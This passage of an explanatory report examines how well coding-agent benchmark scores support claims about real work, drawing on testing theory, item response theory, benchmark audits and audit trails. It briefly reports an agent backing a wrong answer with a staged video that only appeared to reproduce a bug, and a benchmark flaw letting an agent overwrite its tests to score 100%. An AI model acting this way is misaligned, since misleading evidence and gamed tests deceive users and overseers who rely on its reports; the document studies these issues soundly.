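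Scores did predict some of the broad differences between models in October. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity benchmarks and also struggled with Epoch AI's well-defined tasks, which the leading closed models handled best. Epoch AI's test is too small to rank the leading models, since it has 11 tasks and each was attempted once.

### Comparing scores with results across models

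None of these trials and records correlates benchmark scores with field results across models, as psychologists correlate hiring-test scores with job performance. METR's maintainer study covered five models, but it used old benchmark tasks rather than current work. METR is still studying how benchmark success relates to real-world impact, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

A correlation between scores and results in real software work would be hard to establish. Public records usually identify the product, such as Cursor, but not the model behind it. There are also few leading models to compare. With only eight, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94, so the true correlation could be almost zero or very strong.

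Scores may also predict results better for some types of work than for others. METR (2026) warned in July that benchmarks of AI research often use problems unlike those at the leading AI companies. An agent may do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have already refined.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a good result. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Luu asked Codex which change had introduced a bug. Codex gave several wrong answers and supported one with a video from an artificial set-up that only appeared to reproduce the bug. After Luu discovered this, Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu still considered it a huge time saver. Researchers would count this case as a success if they measured time saved, but not if they required the agent to succeed unaided.

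A company could avoid the problem of task choice by randomly assigning incoming tasks to agents and having reviewers judge the patches without knowing which agent wrote them. If one agent's true acceptance rate were 60% and another's 70%, the company would need about 350 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could do this, but a small team might not have that many suitable tasks before a new model replaces one of the agents.

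## How can one check that a measurement supports the claim made from it?

A team with too few tasks to run its own trial has to rely on published scores. Someone might claim that an agent can take over nearly half of a team's pull requests because it scores 45% on FrontierCode 2.0. That conclusion depends on several assumptions about the score, the tasks and the team.

Specialists in educational and psychological testing call checking such assumptions *validation*. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, divides it into two arguments. The *interpretive argument* sets out every step from the score to the conclusion, and the *validity argument* presents the evidence that those steps are sound. Kane advised testers to concentrate on the steps most likely to fail, rather than collect whatever evidence was easiest to get.

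For a coding benchmark, the interpretive argument has three links:

1. from the recorded score to the agent's true success on these tasks;
2. from these tasks to a defined kind of work;
3. from that kind of work to the decision at hand.

Weaknesses in the links compound. In Caban's example, an evaluation with three stages that lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid information keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, of it. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured all three losses for any of the benchmarks Caban examined.

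### Testing the claim link by link

The 45% matches Claude Opus 5.5's published score of 45.5%, which is an average mark, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate on an earlier version was slightly higher than its average mark. If the same ratio holds here, about 49% of Opus 5.5's patches met every blocker.

The grader may also have made mistakes, and Cognition hasn't published separate rates for wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. If the grader rejected 20% of good patches and accepted 5% of bad ones, the true success rate would be (0.49 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 59%. If those two error rates were swapped, it would be 39%. "Nearly half" is therefore a reasonable but rough guess for these tasks.

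The score is much weaker evidence of how Opus 5.5 would perform on a team's own pull requests. The margin of error for the benchmark's 132 tasks covers only other tasks that Cognition might choose in the same way. A team's pull requests may be smaller, involve private code or depend on unwritten agreements between colleagues. Difficulty alone can change the result enormously, as it did between the hardest and easiest tasks of version 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 might therefore succeed on far more or far less than 45% of the team's pull requests.

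Even if the agent succeeded on exactly 45% of the team's pull requests, the team would not save 45% of its work. Suppose the team has 100 pull requests. Sixty take an hour each and 40 take eight hours each, for a total of 380 hours. The agent succeeds on 40 of the short ones and five of the long ones, so it replaces 80 hours of work, or 21%. The team also has to review the 55 patches it will reject. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 18 hours and reduces the saving to 16%. The saving would be larger if people could quickly repair some of the rejected patches.

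Cognition's test supports the narrower claim that Claude Opus 5.5, at its best effort setting and without revision, met the essential criteria on roughly half of its attempts at 132 demanding open-source tasks. That is a good reason to try the agent on the team's own work, but not to reassign half of that work to it. A broader claim needs new evidence, not a more persuasive interpretation of the old score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) applies the same principle to AI systems for recruitment.

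### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which American professional bodies publish, list five sources of evidence about validity, as Sireci and Padilla explain. Each has a counterpart for coding benchmarks:

| Evidence from | A check on a coding benchmark |
|---|---|
| Content | Compare the mix of tasks with a list of the team's actual work |
| How answers are produced | Read transcripts to see whether the agent worked out the fix or looked it up |
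| Internal structure | See whether tasks that should need the same skill rank agents similarly, and whether the scoring rule suits the work |
| Relation to other measures | Compare the scores with maintainers' verdicts on the same agents |
| Consequences | Track what happens after people act on the scores |

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two main threats to validity: a test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, or its score may depend on something irrelevant to that ability. For example, a coding task is harder for an irrelevant reason if its hidden tests require a function name that the task doesn't state, and easier for an irrelevant reason if the agent remembers the fix. What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. An agent's familiarity with Django is relevant to a claim about its ability to work on Django, but may not be relevant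 to a claim about its general programming ability.

A benchmark's omissions are harder to notice than its faulty tasks. In most coding benchmarks, for example, every task requires a change to the code. Mehta tested the opposite case by applying the accepted fix before giving the agent the original bug report. The agent should have left the code alone, but each of the four models edited it in 60% to 90% of its runs. This habit doesn't lower an agent's score on an ordinary benchmark, but it can lead to unnecessary edits in real use, where bug reports are sometimes out of date.

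*Internal structure.* An average lets success on some tasks make up for failure on others. Messick discusses this problem in a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, where a student can get a good total while lacking a skill the course requires. An agent might likewise fix ordinary bugs well and fail at security fixes. Separate scores for each kind of task would show this, but with little precision. If 20 of a benchmark's tasks were security fixes and the agent solved half of them, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way.

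In Messick's view, a harmful consequence counts against a test's validity only if it results from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a company adopts an agent because of its high score, and the agent then introduces security holes. If the benchmark never tested security, the harm shows that the evidence was incomplete. If the benchmark results showed poor security and the company ignored them, the company made a bad decision.

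In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. Keeping these apart is useful for coding agents, because an agent might be able to fix 60% of a team's bugs and still cost too much. Dividing the argument into links separates the two concerns without settling the dispute over the word.

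Under Standard 1.4, which the California State Personnel Board quotes in its selection manual, anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new use. By that rule, a manager who uses FrontierCode to plan staffing can't leave the justification to Cognition.

### What agreement between benchmarks can show

If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank agents similarly. Psychologists call such agreement *convergent* evidence. A weak correlation between measures of abilities that are supposed to differ is *discriminant* evidence. *CoworkerBench* found some of both in its simulated office, where general capability correlated strongly with most of the measured behaviour but weakly with keeping information confidential.

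Mehta found that two measures clearly disagreed on the same runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in 70% of its runs, the lowest share of the four models, but solved 50% of the tasks, the second-highest share. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run but solved fewer tasks than Gemini. A company that monitors only whether its agents finish their work could therefore choose the wrong agent.

Close agreement is harder to interpret, because it can have several causes:

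- *Shared ability.* Both benchmarks require the same skill.
- *Shared training.* A developer may train a model on both kinds of task at once. Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so even unrelated benchmarks can correlate across models of different ages.
- *Shared flaws.* Both benchmarks may use published fixes or have tests that miss the same mistakes.

One way to distinguish general ability from the effects of training is to train a model on certain tasks and test whether it improves on others. Evtikhiev, at the software company JetBrains, reports that models improved dramatically on the tasks used for training, but often not on other benchmarks or even on slightly different tasks in the same codebase. A developer could therefore raise a model's score without improving its general skill as much.

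Evaluators can check whether measurements share a flaw by measuring two skills with two methods. Suppose hidden tests and maintainers each grade agents' bug fixes and new features. If bug-fix scores from the tests correlate at 0.9 with feature scores from the tests, but only at 0.5 with bug-fix scores from maintainers, the scores depend more on the grading method than on the skill. Adding another benchmark with hidden tests would do little to show whether the scores reflect skill, because it could share the same flaw.

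Low agreement between benchmarks can also mislead, because random error weakens correlations. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.8 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another, the expected correlation between the two benchmarks is at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if both measure the same ability.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Test makers often use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers from the same results. A common version is:

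p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, θ is the agent's ability, *d* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. METR's time-horizon formula has the same shape, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, while item response theory estimates difficulty from which agents succeed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model a single ability, which together should predict the model's scores. The index can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models' scores link those benchmarks.

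Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and *a* is 1 for both. Agent A took only the easy benchmark and scored 73%, while Agent B took only the hard one and scored 50%. The formula gives A an ability of 1 and B an ability of 2. It predicts that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark and A would score 27% on the hard one. B is therefore probably the better agent, despite its lower raw score.

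The method can also reveal problems. If the formula predicts that a model will score 50% on a coding benchmark and it scores 80%, the model may be unusually good at coding or may have had access to the answers. The calculation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows where to read transcripts. For an individual task, a negative *a* means stronger agents fail more often than weaker ones, which is a good reason to check the hidden tests.

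A single ability score estimated from many benchmarks hides differences between skills and includes any flaws the benchmarks share. Its units are also arbitrary, so a five-point lead can't be converted into the additional share of a team's pull requests that the stronger model could complete. The score can support a claim that one model is generally stronger than another, but not a claim about how well either would do a particular job.

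### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Two large reviews suggest that benchmark makers often leave these links unsupported. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and further screening, mostly by a language model, left 445 for 29 experts to review. Each of the 445 papers introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and 5.7% of them were about writing code.

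- 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 32% compared models with people.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Bean and colleagues illustrate their recommendations with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but want a clearer argument before anyone uses it to measure logical reasoning. The claim about pull requests is further from what FrontierCode tests than a claim about logical reasoning is from what GSM8K tests.

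The review's figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as FrontierCode and DeepSWE, which could be better or worse than the review's average.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests ten popular benchmarks directly, using a three-part Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the intended ability. *Outcome validity* means that the grader correctly recognises success. *Reporting* covers openness, known flaws and statistics. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

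Several faults had large effects:

- In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Those tasks were deliberately impossible, and the grader only checked that nothing had changed.
- In SWE-Lancer, the test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could replace every test with one that always passed and score 100%.
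- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests varied too little.
- In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, changes to real websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks. This lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, so their results don't show how common such faults are in general. But they confirmed the faults by experiment, so their results are stronger evidence about particular benchmarks than a review of papers would be.

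The checklist gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, but a single failure can make every score worthless, as in SWE-Lancer. Users should therefore look at which items failed as well as the total. Benchmark makers have begun to apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does so and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its benchmark's main gap. Such self-assessments are useful to readers, though an outside assessor might find faults the makers missed.

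### Audit trails and private tasks

Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing models. Ganhotra proposes a simple rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with:

- an account of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed;
- the unstated details that the tests require;
- the steps taken against leaks;
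- the remaining uncertainty;
- a second score, if some of the tasks are cleaner than the rest.

The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. Gorinova and colleagues would add the exact versions of the harness, environment and tasks, as well as at least one run that changes something other than the model.

An audit trail would supply much of the evidence that a recorded score reflects true success. But publishing a full list of unstated requirements could reveal the answers to private tasks. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

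This division is sensible, but publishing the design would not have exposed the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI found by examining the tasks. Private benchmarks therefore also need auditors who can see everything and have no stake in the ranking. NIST plays this role in face recognition, where it tests companies' systems on images it keeps secret. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI, by contrast, both sells training data and runs private leaderboards.

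Benchmark makers could also publish an anonymous table with one row per task, giving the task's type, the auditor's verdict on it and each agent's result. Outsiders could then recalculate scores without the faulty tasks and compare agents task by task. They would still have to trust the auditor, but the table would reveal almost nothing about the solutions.

The trail should also list unpublished attempts. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model and published only the strongest. Choosing the best of 27 versions tends to inflate the published score, as does choosing the best-scoring effort setting.

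### A procedure for reading a new score

A reader can check a new score by working through these steps in order. If a step fails, the reader should claim only what the earlier steps support.

1. *Write out the claim.* Name the agent, the kind of work, the conditions and the decision that depends on it.
2. *Identify what was tested.* Find the model, harness, effort setting, benchmark version and number of runs. Check whether the score is a pass rate or an average mark, and who ran the test.
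3. *Check the grader.* Look for an audit of the tasks and for separate rates of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances.
4. *Check for exposure and shortcuts.* Find out whether the solutions were public before the model's training ended, and whether the agent could look them up.
5. *Work out the margin of error.* Compare agents only on the same version, and task by task if the results are available.
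6. *Compare the tasks with the intended work.* List what the benchmark leaves out, and check whether its tasks are easier or harder.
7. *Look for a different kind of measurement.* A maintainer's review or a field trial adds more than another benchmark with the same kind of tests.
8. *Try the agent on recent work of one's own.* Count the hours saved after review and repair, and compare the result with what the decision requires.
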